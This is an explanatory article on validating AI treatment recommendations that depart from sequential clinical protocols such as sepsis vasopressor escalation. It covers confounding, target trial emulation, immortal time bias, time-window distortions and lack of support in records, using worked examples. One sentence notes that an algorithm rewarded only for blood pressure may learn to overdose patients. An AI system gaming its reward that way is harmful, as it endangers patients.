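# Validating AI recommendations that depart from established sequential protocols

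## How a departure from protocol can look better than it is

A sequential protocol is an established rule for choosing the next step in a process from what has happened so far. Medicine relies on such rules wherever treatment unfolds over hours or months. For example, doctors might start one drug, check the response, and add a second drug if the response is poor. Some AI systems now recommend a different next step from the protocol's. Validating such a recommendation means finding out whether patients would do better if their doctors followed it. This is hard because the evidence usually comes from old records, and the people who chose the treatments only partly recorded their reasons.

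Much of the research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026 edition) set out the international protocol for treating it. When blood pressure collapses, doctors first give intravenous fluid, at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight within three hours. If the pressure stays low, they start norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. If the dose keeps climbing, they add a second such drug, vasopressin, and if that is not enough, a third, epinephrine.

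For a patient four hours into treatment on a low, steady dose of norepinephrine, the protocol is to continue norepinephrine alone. An AI policy, meaning the rule an AI uses to recommend the next action from a patient's recorded history, might recommend starting vasopressin at once. A departure is a decision point like this one, where the AI policy and the protocol recommend different actions. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing AI rule for this decision, called OVISS. Its developers derived it from data on 3,608 patients and reported lower mortality where care had followed it.

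Statisticians call any rule of this kind, whether a committee or a computer produced it, an adaptive treatment strategy. Both the protocol and the AI policy may differ from current practice, which is what doctors did in the records. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinician's guide to reading AI studies, points out that doctors' use of vasopressin in septic shock varies a great deal. Without that variation, the records would contain no different treatment decisions to compare.

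### Why a departure deserves a hearing

The guideline's panel grades the certainty of the evidence behind each step, and some grades are too low to assume that a departure is an error. The certainty is low for the 30 millilitres of fluid, and very low both for giving fluid before blood-pressure drugs and for adding epinephrine. It is moderate for adding vasopressin, but that grade doesn't settle when to add it. The 2021 edition suggested adding it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a threshold that Zhang and colleagues note came from expert practice and not from randomised evidence. The certainty is high for choosing norepinephrine over dopamine, an older alternative, so an AI policy that started with dopamine would be much harder to justify.

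Protocols also treat different patients alike, as their writers recognise. The guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong recommendations, which suit nearly everyone in the relevant situation, from conditional ones, where the right choice may vary with the patient's values, the clinical circumstances or the hospital's resources. Most of the steps above are conditional. The guideline also describes a trial in Zambia that compared an early resuscitation protocol with standard care in patients with sepsis and low blood pressure. Patients under the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in the first six hours, against 2.0 litres under standard care, and 48.1% of them died in hospital, against 33%. The protocol had looked reasonable, and it took a trial to show that it did worse than the doctors' ordinary judgement. An AI policy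 that looks reasonable could also do worse than the care it replaces, and finding out may likewise take a trial.

### How an AI policy comes out of old records

Many of these policies come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of decisions with good long-run results. At each decision point, the algorithm picks an action, such as a dose of a drug, based on the state, a summary of the patient's history that can include vital signs, laboratory results and treatments so far. A reward, perhaps one point for survival to discharge, scores what follows. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn that the choice of reward matters, because an algorithm whose reward depends only on blood pressure may learn to overdose patients with the drugs that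 raise it.

A reinforcement learning system can learn a board game by trial and error, but experimenting on patients in the same way could kill them. Most such systems in healthcare therefore learn from fixed records of past care, as Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, and researchers evaluate them on such records too. They estimate the value of a policy, which is the average outcome if every eligible patient received care according to it. Estimating that value from data gathered while doctors followed some other policy is called off-policy evaluation. Zhao criticizes researchers in the field for reading a high score on past data as evidence of better care, even though the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the records capture incompletely.

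### A drug that does nothing

An invented example shows how large the resulting mistake can be. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are robust and 500 are frail. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, but nobody records it. The drug has no effect, and 90% of the robust patients and 60% of the frail patients survive regardless of treatment. Doctors are wary of giving the drug early to frail patients, so they give it early to 400 of the robust patients and only 100 of the frail ones.

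| | Drug given early | Drug not given early |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 360 of 400 survive (90%) | 90 of 100 survive (90%) |
| Frail | 60 of 100 survive (60%) | 240 of 400 survive (60%) |
| Everyone | 420 of 500 survive (84%) | 330 of 500 survive (66%) |

An analyst working from the records has only the bottom row, where early treatment appears to raise survival by 18 percentage points. If someone had recorded which patients were frail, the analyst could have compared survival separately among robust and frail patients and found no gain in either group.

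This is confounding, a distortion that arises when something influences both the action chosen and the outcome. The arithmetic is a matter of weights. Robust patients make up 80% of the early group, so its survival is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. They make up 20% of the other group, which gives 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66. But a policy of giving everyone the drug early would apply to the whole population, half of it robust, and its value is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75. A policy of giving it early to nobody has the same value. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the distinction in general form. With R for the reward, a for the action and u for the hidden factor, and leaving out whatever the record does contain:

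- average reward among those who happened to receive a: Σ E[R | a, u] × P(u | a)
- average reward if everyone received a: Σ E[R | a, u] × P(u)

In the example, the false gain is the imbalance in treatment multiplied by the difference in prognosis, (0.8 − 0.2) × (90 − 60) = 18, so it would disappear if doctors ignored frailty when prescribing or if frailty were unrelated to survival.

An algorithm rewarded for survival would learn from these records to recommend the drug early for everybody. Evaluating that policy on the same records, with frailty still missing, would give an estimated survival of 84%, compared with the 75% that current practice achieved. The same confounding would bias both the recommendation and its evaluation. A concordance analysis, which compares patients whose care happened to match the AI's recommendation with patients whose care did not, would make the policy look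 even better, because it would compare the two figures in the bottom row, 84% and 66%.

Collecting more records does not correct the error. With 1,000 patients, the usual 95% interval around the 18 points runs from roughly 13 to 23, which excludes zero. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval would narrow around the same wrong figure. Even a harmful drug could look beneficial. If early treatment lowered survival by 5 points in both groups, the early group would show 79% survival and the drug would still seem to add 13 points.

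Confounding can also make a treatment look more harmful than it is. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of severely ill patients who receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and die more often. The same pattern appears in the vasopressin data that Zhang and colleagues drew from an American intensive-care database. Among patients who received vasopressin on top of norepinephrine within about three hours of the onset of shock, 53.8% died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. But the vasopressin patients had started out sicker, with a median dose of blood-pressure drugs more than twice as high. After the researchers adjusted for 24 recorded characteristics, the estimated difference in deaths within 14 days was 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from 7.8 points fewer to 5.5 points more. On the raw figures, an AI policy that withheld vasopressin from everybody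 would have appeared to prevent many deaths.

Adjustment could do that much because the database held measures of severity, but it may not have held all the ones that mattered. Analyses of this kind assume no unrecorded confounding, which means that, given the recorded history, doctors chose each action independently of how the case would have turned out. Hernán and Robins (2024) state in *Causal Inference* that data cannot confirm this assumption, known as sequential exchangeability. The 1,000 patients show why, since a drug that truly raised survival from 66% to 84% would produce exactly the same bottom row if it were given at random to half of a uniform population.

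The comparison within each group works because 100 frail patients received the drug early and 100 robust ones did not. If doctors had never given it early to a frail patient, we could not tell from the records how early treatment affects frail patients, even with frailty recorded. The requirement that the records contain enough similar cases in which doctors took the recommended actions is called support.

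### What a sequence adds

Protocols involve more than the single decision considered so far, and an early action changes the patient's condition, on which the next decision depends. Vasopressin reduces the amount of norepinephrine a patient needs, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. The doctor looks at the norepinephrine dose when deciding what to do next. By the sixth hour, that dose reflects both how ill the patient is and the effect of the treatment under study. Hernán and Robins call this loop treatment-confounder feedback.

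Leaving the later dose out of the analysis confounds the comparison, because doctors acted on that dose. Including it by the ordinary methods means comparing patients after grouping them by something the treatment itself has changed. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) identifies this as another source of bias. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) describes the same problem outside sepsis, with epoetin, a drug for the anaemia of kidney failure. Doctors set the epoetin dose by the patient's haemoglobin level, which earlier doses have already changed.

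Hernán and Robins describe an invented trial with 32,000 people who have HIV. In the first month, the investigators assign treatment by coin toss. They then measure each person's CD4 count, a gauge of the immune system, and randomly assign treatment again for the second month, with a 40% chance of treatment if the count is high and an 80% chance if it is low. Treatment raises the CD4 count but has no effect on the final health score, where higher is better.

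| First month | CD4 count afterwards | People | Of whom treated in second month | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | High | 4,000 | 1,600 | 84 |
| Untreated | Low | 12,000 | 9,600 | 52 |
| Treated | High | 8,000 | 3,200 | 76 |
| Treated | Low | 8,000 | 6,400 | 44 |

People treated in both months have an average score of 54.7, and people treated in neither have an average of 68.0, so treatment appears to lower the score by 13.3 points. Because the CD4 count influenced who got the second treatment, the natural remedy is to compare people with the same count. Among people with high counts, the scores are 76 for the treated and 84 for the untreated; among those with low counts, they are 44 and 52. Treatment now appears to lower the score by 8 points in both groups, so no weighted average of the two differences can give the true effect, which is zero.

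The comparison fails because a high count means different things in the two arms. An untreated person with a high count has a mild case, while a treated person with the same count may have a worse case that the drug has masked. A person whose count is low despite treatment is probably very ill. Sorting by the count therefore pairs treated people with untreated people whose underlying illness is milder. Regression with the count as a covariate has the same problem because it also compares people with the same count.

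The solution is to weight the results of each course of treatment by the CD4 counts that the course produces. Half of those treated in the first month had high counts afterwards, so always treating gives 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60. Only a quarter of the untreated had high counts, so never treating gives 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60. The difference is zero, which is correct. This calculation is the g-formula, which Robins first described in 1986. It is one of a family of techniques called g-methods, which solve the feedback problem only if the factors that drive treatment are recorded. In the HIV example, the investigators had measured the only factor that drove the second treatment. If doctors had been acting on an unrecorded impression of frailty, the g-formula would have given a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

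### Three explanations of an apparent gain

When an analysis estimates that more patients would survive under an AI policy than under current practice, the reason may be that the policy is better. It may have picked up a pattern in who benefits from a drug, or when, that a single threshold for everyone misses. How believable this is depends partly on what else is known about the treatment. The benefit attributed to OVISS was larger than randomised trials of vasopressin would suggest. *ABC’S of AI* treats this as a reason for caution, but says that the choice of patients and the timing could plausibly explain the difference.

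Or the comparison is confounded, as with the drug that does nothing. This kind of gain can pass every test of stability. It persists in larger samples, and it may well reappear at another hospital, because doctors there are probably also wary of giving the drug to frail patients.

The estimate can also be wrong because of chance or faulty data. Chance is a bigger threat than the size of these databases suggests, because the more decisions a case involves, the fewer patients received care that agrees with the AI throughout, and the smaller the effective sample becomes. Even a comparison of single decisions can be unreliable. In their main database, Zhang and colleagues estimated that adding epinephrine cut mortality by 9.7 percentage points, with an interval that just excluded zero. In a second database, with 568 patients, they estimated that it raised mortality by 0.7 points, but the interval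 ran from a 26-point decrease to a 28-point increase, which is too wide to confirm or refute the first result.

Faulty data are harder to spot. Zhao observes that an action listed in a hospital record may be the order for a drug and not its delivery. Hernán and Robins show that, in a sequence of treatments, random errors in the record of past treatment can do more than blur a real effect. They can create an apparent effect where none exists, because the analyst has to adjust for past treatment.

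These explanations can all be true at once. A reported gain of 10 points might combine a true gain of 3 with 5 from confounding and 2 from luck, and nobody could work out the split from the total alone. Studying more patients will shrink the part due to luck, and an audit of the records may catch the errors. The part due to confounding will remain until somebody measures what the doctors were reacting to or assigns the treatment at random.

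## Specifying the two strategies and the timing of each decision

Before a randomised trial enrols its first patient, the investigators write down who may enter, what each group will receive, when follow-up starts and which outcome they will count. Analysts of old records can write the same document for the trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as the data allow. Epidemiologists call the imagined trial the target trial and the analysis its emulation. The method can't supply a missing measure of frailty, but it does protect against errors that researchers introduce through study design. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022, 70% of which had at least one such error.

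### Writing the trial down

For the choice between adding vasopressin early and continuing norepinephrine alone, the document might look like this:

| Component | Choice |
|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Adults with septic shock who have just started norepinephrine and have not had vasopressin |
| Start of follow-up | The moment norepinephrine starts |
| Decision points | Every hour for 48 hours, until vasopressin starts |
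| Permitted actions | Start vasopressin at a fixed dose, or continue without it |
| AI strategy | Start vasopressin within an hour of the AI policy first recommending it |
| Protocol strategy | Start vasopressin within an hour of norepinephrine reaching 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute |
| Outcome | Death from any cause within 28 days |
| Comparison | Difference in 28-day mortality if every patient followed one strategy or the other |

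The rows for decision points and permitted actions, which a trial of a single dose of one drug would not need, determine what counts as a departure from the protocol. If decisions came only once a day, an AI policy that started vasopressin at hour 2 and a protocol that started it at hour 9 would look identical.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a similar plan for a real trial of the same question, known as VASSPR. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between recommending vasopressin once the dose of other blood-pressure drugs reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and recommending it at 0.4. Patients enter when they start such a drug, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. Doctors remain free to ignore the recommendation, so the trial will measure the effect of recommending earlier vasopressin. Old records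 can't show the effect of giving doctors an AI's advice, because the doctors in them never saw it. Under the right assumptions, the records can show what would happen if doctors always followed that advice.

Analysts rarely get the plan right at the first attempt. They may find, for instance, that hardly any patients received vasopressin in the first hour, and so allow a longer delay. Revising the plan is reasonable, but *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) warns against using the same data to refine the plan and to estimate the effect, because a conventional 95% confidence interval may then contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. The paper proposes splitting the sample, using one part to settle the plan and the other to run the analysis. Publishing the plan in advance would let outsiders check that the analysts followed it, but according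 to the meta-analysis *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, only 35% of emulation studies are registered.

Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because old records cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. The objection is fair, and a careful plan should not make anyone more confident that the data include all the doctors' reasons for their decisions.

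### Choosing the comparator

The protocol, current practice and the AI policy can all differ. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives the norepinephrine dose at which vasopressin is added under each. The guideline range is about 0.25 to 0.50, doctors added it at a median of 0.37, and the OVISS rule recommended adding it at a median of about 0.20.

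An AI policy can be better than current practice and still be worse than the protocol. Suppose that 78% of patients survive if they get the protocol's next step on time and 70% survive if they get it late, and that half get it late because the ward is busy. Survival under current practice is then 74%. An AI policy with 77% survival is 3 points better than current practice but 1 point worse than the protocol followed on time. A hospital that knew only about the 3-point improvement might buy the AI when a reminder to follow the protocol would have saved more lives.

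Current practice is easier to use as a comparison because its value is the average outcome in the records. The value of the protocol followed properly is as hard to estimate as the value of the AI policy, because in both cases the analyst has to work out what would have happened under a rule that doctors did not consistently follow. Comparing the AI policy with current practice is useful for judging whether patients would do better than they do now, but it does not show that the AI has improved on the protocol.

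CHEST Physician, a magazine for lung and intensive-care doctors, reported that the OVISS rule lowered the odds of death in hospital by 19% relative to usual care. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, told the magazine that this did not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at such decisions, but that starting vasopressin earlier is better, which the guidelines already recommend. The median doses support her only in part, since the doctors' 0.37 was inside the guideline range and the AI's 0.20 was below it. But the medians don't show that some patients got vasopressin much later than the guideline advises, and some of the gain may have come from them. To find out, an analyst would have to estimate the value of the protocol as well.

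The analyst has to turn the protocol into a rule precise enough to apply to every patient. A dose range of 0.25 to 0.50 is too loose, so the analyst has to pick a dose in advance or evaluate both ends of the range. The rule also has to cover exceptions. A doctor who withholds vasopressin because the patient's gut has a poor blood supply may be applying the protocol sensibly, so the plan should specify whether the protocol strategy allows it.

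### Fixing the AI policy

The AI strategy must also be a definite rule. The evaluators should freeze one version of the model, together with any prompt, settings and software that turn its output into a recommendation. If the developer retrains the model halfway through, the result will describe a mixture of two policies, one of which is no longer available.

Evaluators should also list every input and when it became available. If a nurse draws blood at 14:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 15:10, the AI can't use that result for a decision at 14:30. It can never use a diagnosis code that the billing office entered after discharge. An old database may hold all of these in the same row, so it is easy to give the AI information it would not have at the bedside.

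Many off-policy methods need the probability that the AI policy would take each action in the records. For a policy that always gives the same answer to the same input, that probability is 1 or 0, and a single disagreement between doctor and AI removes the patient's whole course of treatment from the estimate. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a common workaround called softening. They evaluate a policy that follows the AI's choice 90% of the time and otherwise acts as doctors would:

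probability of an action = 0.9 × (1 if the AI recommends it, 0 if not) + 0.1 × (probability that doctors take it)

If the AI recommends vasopressin where doctors start it 20% of the time, the softened policy starts it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. This keeps more patients in the analysis, but the estimate is now for a slightly different policy, and the difference grows over a long sequence. With 20 such decisions in a row, the softened policy would follow the AI every time in only 19% of cases.

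A language model may give different answers to the same record, so evaluators have to estimate its probabilities by running it repeatedly. They could submit the record 100 times as it stood at the decision point, with the settings the hospital would use, and count the answers. If 83 recommend starting vasopressin, the estimated probability is 0.83, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.90. The evaluators also need a rule, set in advance, for sorting free-text answers into the permitted actions, including whether "consider vasopressin if the pressure falls again" means start or wait. A hospital might instead plan to run the model 100 times and show doctors only the majority answer, which would be a different policy because it would recommend vasopressin for this patient almost every time.

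### When follow-up starts

In a trial, a patient qualifies, receives an assignment and starts follow-up at practically the same moment, known as time zero. Records have no moment of assignment, so analysts often classify patients by the treatment they eventually got. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) explain in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* that this causes immortal time bias. A patient has to survive long enough to receive the treatment, so the treated group gets a stretch of follow-up during which nobody in it can die.

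Take 1,000 patients who start norepinephrine, and suppose that vasopressin has no effect. In the first six hours 100 of them die, before anybody has given vasopressin. At hour 6, doctors toss a coin for each of the 900 survivors and give the drug to 450. In each half, 90 patients (20%) later die. An analyst who groups patients by the treatment they received gets this:

| Group | Patients | Deaths before hour 6 | Later deaths | Mortality |
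|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received vasopressin | 450 | 0 | 90 | 20% |
| Did not receive it | 550 | 100 | 90 | 35% |

The useless drug seems to lower mortality by 15 percentage points. A coin decided who got the drug, so there is no confounding. The whole difference comes from counting every early death against the strategy of not giving the drug. The same error occurs in a concordance analysis that counts patients as matching the AI only once they have received the drug it recommended.

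Starting the clock at hour 6 for treated patients while leaving the others on the original clock still biases the comparison. In *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control*, Morita, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) calculate the error for a treatment that has no effect, assuming two time periods and a constant risk. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups, should be 1, but it comes out as 1 minus the share of patients who go on to start treatment. If 40% start, the ratio is 0.6 and the treatment seems to prevent 40% of events.

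The same researchers then analysed 148,118 Japanese patients on statins, some of whom later added a fibrate, another type of cholesterol drug. When they started everyone's follow-up at entry to the cohort and grouped patients by later treatment, the fibrate appeared to protect against heart attacks and strokes, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. When they started follow-up at the first fibrate dose for each treated patient, and at the same point after entry for a matched untreated patient, the fibrate appeared harmful, with a ratio of 1.18. The choice of time zero reversed the apparent effect, and both confidence intervals excluded 1.

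In the vasopressin example, the solution is to make two copies of each of the 1,000 patients and assign one copy to "vasopressin by hour 6" and the other to "no vasopressin". The 100 early deaths count under both strategies because those patients had not yet departed from either. At hour 6, the analyst stops following each copy whose treatment no longer fits its strategy, which leaves 450 survivors under each. Those 450 must represent all 900 survivors, so each counts twice, and their 90 deaths become 180. Mortality is (100 + 180) / 1,000 = 28% under both strategies, which is correct because the drug has no effect in this example.

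Counting each patient twice works here because a coin toss decided the treatment. In real records, the weight has to reflect how likely each patient was to stay on the strategy given the recorded history, so the method still assumes no unrecorded confounding. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies using the target trial framework*, call the procedure clone-censor-weight and describe its use in studying the length of chemotherapy for colon cancer. When researchers grouped patients by how long their treatment had lasted, the shorter course appeared to more than triple the death rate, with a hazard ratio of 3.33. With cloning, the ratio was 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial, but the interval was wide (0.43 to 2.14).

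Cloning suits sequential protocols because a patient's treatment often fits competing rules for hours. A patient on a norepinephrine dose of 0.05 fits both "add vasopressin at 0.1" and "add it at 0.4", and one whose dose never reaches 0.1 fits both throughout. Analysts don't have to guess which rule such a patient was following, because both copies stay in the analysis.

The plan also needs a grace period, which is a realistic allowance for delay. A doctor who accepts a recommendation at 14:00 may not have the drug running until 14:40. Hernán and colleagues imagine a database in which only five people start aspirin at time zero but 5,000 start within three months, so a rule requiring an immediate start would be impossible to study. *Timing of nebulized colistimethate sodium following bronchodilator airway conditioning in hospital-acquired pneumonia* uses a 90-minute grace period to compare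 earlier with later use of an inhaled antibiotic after a drug that opens the airways. A copy assigned to early treatment stays in the analysis until minute 90, and one assigned to late treatment leaves if the antibiotic starts before then.

An analyst who wants to study departures one at a time must also choose which eligible times to use, because the same patient may qualify at hour 2, hour 3 and hour 4. Hernán and colleagues accept using the first eligible time, a random one, or all of them as a series of small trials, provided that the margin of error accounts for the repeated patients. The serial approach corrected an earlier result about statins. As Hansford and colleagues recount, a study that compared people who had taken statins for more than four years with non-users found an odds ratio of 0.23 for lung cancer. When other researchers compared people starting statins with people not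 starting them, month after month, they found no effect on cancer (hazard ratio 1.02).

### Which state goes with which action

Researchers can also introduce timing errors when they turn a continuous record into the rows an algorithm learns from. Most reinforcement learning studies of sepsis divide each stay into four-hour windows and summarise the patient's condition and treatment in each.

Suppose researchers summarize a patient's blood pressure over a window from 8:00 to 12:00. The mean pressure is 54 at 8:00 and 52 at 9:00, so the doctor starts norepinephrine at 9:15. The pressure rises to 68 at 10:00 and 74 at 11:00. The average for the window is 62 and the last reading is 74. If the researchers pair either value with the action in the same window, the doctor appears to have started norepinephrine at a pressure of 62, or even 74, which is above the usual target of 65. The doctor was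 responding to the reading of 52. Because both values reflect the drug's effect, an algorithm may learn that norepinephrine goes with good outcomes in patients whose pressure is nearly normal.

The AI could not work this way at the bedside. At noon, it would have the summary for 8:00 to 12:00 and would have to recommend an action for the next four hours. Pairing each summary with the treatment given in the following four hours puts the training data in the same order. The summary for 8:00 to 12:00 then goes with the treatment given from 12:00 to 16:00, and the norepinephrine started at 9:15 goes with the summary for 4:00 to 8:00.

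Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, warn that the faulty pairing creates a significant risk of look-ahead bias, in which readings taken after an action are mistaken for the reasons behind it. They describe the one-step shift as the recommended remedy.

### How long each time step should be

The shift prevents the AI from learning from measurements taken after a treatment decision, but with long windows it creates another distortion. The norepinephrine started at 9:15 now follows a summary that ended at 8:00, when the pressure may still have been normal. The low readings at 8:00 and 9:00 fall in the next summary, so the pressure appears to drop after the drug was given.

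Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping data into time windows reverses the apparent order of cause and effect, using the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for cases where a nurse or doctor changed the insulin rate after an abnormal glucose reading. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one, so the reading and the response usually fell in the same window. Even with the one-step shift, grouping reversed the order in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

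To find out whether the distortion matters, the researchers ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. US regulators accept the simulator as a substitute for animal tests. An AI agent acted as a competent but imperfect doctor, adjusting insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers recorded its decisions and prepared four versions of the data: one with the original timing, one with a decision filled in every 10 minutes, one divided into two-hour windows, and one divided into four-hour windows. They trained three algorithms on each version and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients not used in training.

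With four-hour windows, all three algorithms produced policies that did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than policies that learned from the original timing. The researchers also applied a standard off-policy method, which trains a model on past data to predict how well a policy will do. Its predictions were fairly accurate for policies based on the original timing, but for those based on two-hour and four-hour windows, it predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times as high as they achieved. The evaluation failed because it relied on the same distorted records as the training, and a team without a simulator would have had no sign that the predictions were wrong.

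The harm may differ in size in real hospitals. The simulated doctor acted at random intervals, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues also note that their simpler simulated data may be more sensitive to lost information. But the practice they tested is widespread. Of 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 resampled their data into regular intervals, and 45 evaluated their policies only on past records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses 24-hour steps, which its authors admit may miss rapid deterioration.

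Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions and using algorithms that account for their length. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes one, but hardly anyone uses such methods. A smaller change is to shorten the window. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 real intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, using the shifted pairing throughout. To make the comparison fair, they tested each policy on data at all four step lengths, for example by treating a four-hour recommendation as the same recommendation repeated for four hours.

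Policies with 1-hour and 2-hour steps did best overall in one of Sun and Tang's two training set-ups, but the other showed no clear pattern. Even the favourable results are weak evidence. On the 1-hour test data, estimated survival was 96.3% (interval 94.1 to 98.0) for the 2-hour policy and 93.3% (91.6 to 96.4) for the 8-hour policy, compared with 94.1% under the doctors' actual care. The two policies' intervals overlap. Sun and Tang also excluded stays shorter than eight hours, which may have biased the selection of patients, since the length of a stay is unknown when it begins.

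Shorter steps also add decisions, which reduces the effective sample size. In a test set of about 2,750 stays, the estimate for the 8-hour policy on 8-hour data carried as much information as 306 equally weighted patients, compared with 48 for the 1-hour policy on 1-hour data.

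## Checking that the records contain the departure

Records lack support for a departure when doctors hardly ever took the recommended action in similar patients. Suppose an AI policy recommends vasopressin for patients on a low, steady dose of norepinephrine, and no doctor in the database ever gave it to such a patient. To estimate its effect, an analyst would have to extrapolate, perhaps by assuming that vasopressin works as well at low doses of norepinephrine as at high ones. The analyst can't check that assumption against the data, because the data would look the same if vasopressin harmed patients on low doses of norepinephrine.

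Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are on a low, steady dose of norepinephrine alone, and 170 of them survive. The AI policy would treat these 200 differently, but it agrees with the doctors about the other 800, of whom 600 survive. Survival under current practice is 77%. Under the AI policy, the 200 might all die or all survive, so overall survival could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The records are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, and narrowing that range requires an assumption.

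### Actions that doctors rarely took

The most novel departures have the least support in the records, almost by definition, because they are the ones doctors make least often. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments.

Algorithms can also favour actions that are rare in the records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found that policies trained on sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no data on what happens to such patients without treatment, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment,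 which had known bad results.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much results can depend on the extrapolation. It examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulated test bed that other researchers built from intensive-care records. The test bed has 713 patient states and 25 actions, or 17,825 combinations, and doctors took the action more than 20 times in only 2,238 of them. The designers had to invent what happens in the rest. By default, a rarely used action has the average effect of the common actions in the same state. Under an alternative setting, the patient dies immediately. A policy that picks actions at random achieves 78% survival under the default, about the same as the doctors, and 1% under the alternative.

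Alif and colleagues recommend reporting a range for each policy, with a lower limit that counts every unsupported action as fatal and an upper limit that counts every one as life-saving. One policy is certain to beat another only if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. Only 6.6% of comparisons involving at least one policy that takes unsupported actions had a winner by this standard. In a separate set of 19 policies, none was certain to beat the doctors, or even random choice. The 6.6% rises to 46.3% if rare actions in the losing policy are assumed to be no better than the usual ones, but anyone who thinks a novel departure might save lives has little reason to assume this.

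### Agreement over a whole course of treatment

The records can contain too few patients to test a sequence of recommendations directly, even when doctors often take each recommended action. The test needs patients whose doctors did what the AI would have recommended at every step. If doctors match the AI 80% of the time at each of 18 steps, they match it throughout for 0.8^18, or about 1.8%, of patients, which is about 69 in a group of 3,855.

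| Match rate at each step | Share matching at all 18 steps | Patients out of 3,855 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.7% | 1,531 |
| 90% | 15.0% | 579 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 69 |
| 70% | 0.2% | 6 |

This calculation assumes that matches are independent and that all stays are the same length. In practice, matches probably come in runs, because a stable patient who needs nothing at one step often needs nothing at the next.

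Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, but their 2019 guidelines give the effective sample size as "only a few dozen". The 2018 paper gives the exact figure, an average of 25 patients whose treatment matched the AI policy throughout. Only 167 patients matched a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action, which is as close to current practice as a policy with one fixed action per state can get.

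The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps against 13 for the whole group. If 80% of decisions matched at each step, 41% of four-step stays would match throughout, compared with 1.8% of 18-step stays, so short stays are overrepresented among the matches. This kind of selection can produce absurd results. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs, one standard method ranked it above every alternative, because the patients doctors had left untreated were at lower risk to begin with.

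### Effective sample size

Counting exact matches makes sense only for a policy that always gives one answer. For other policies, matching is a matter of degree, and each patient gets an importance weight, w, which is larger the more likely the patient's treatment was under the AI policy relative to current practice. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

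effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

| Weights of ten patients | Σw | Σw² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten weigh 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Five weigh 2, five weigh 0 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| One weighs 10, nine weigh 1 | 19 | 109 | 3.3 |
| One weighs 100, nine weigh 1 | 109 | 10,009 | 1.2 |

In the bottom row, whether one patient lived or died practically decides the result.

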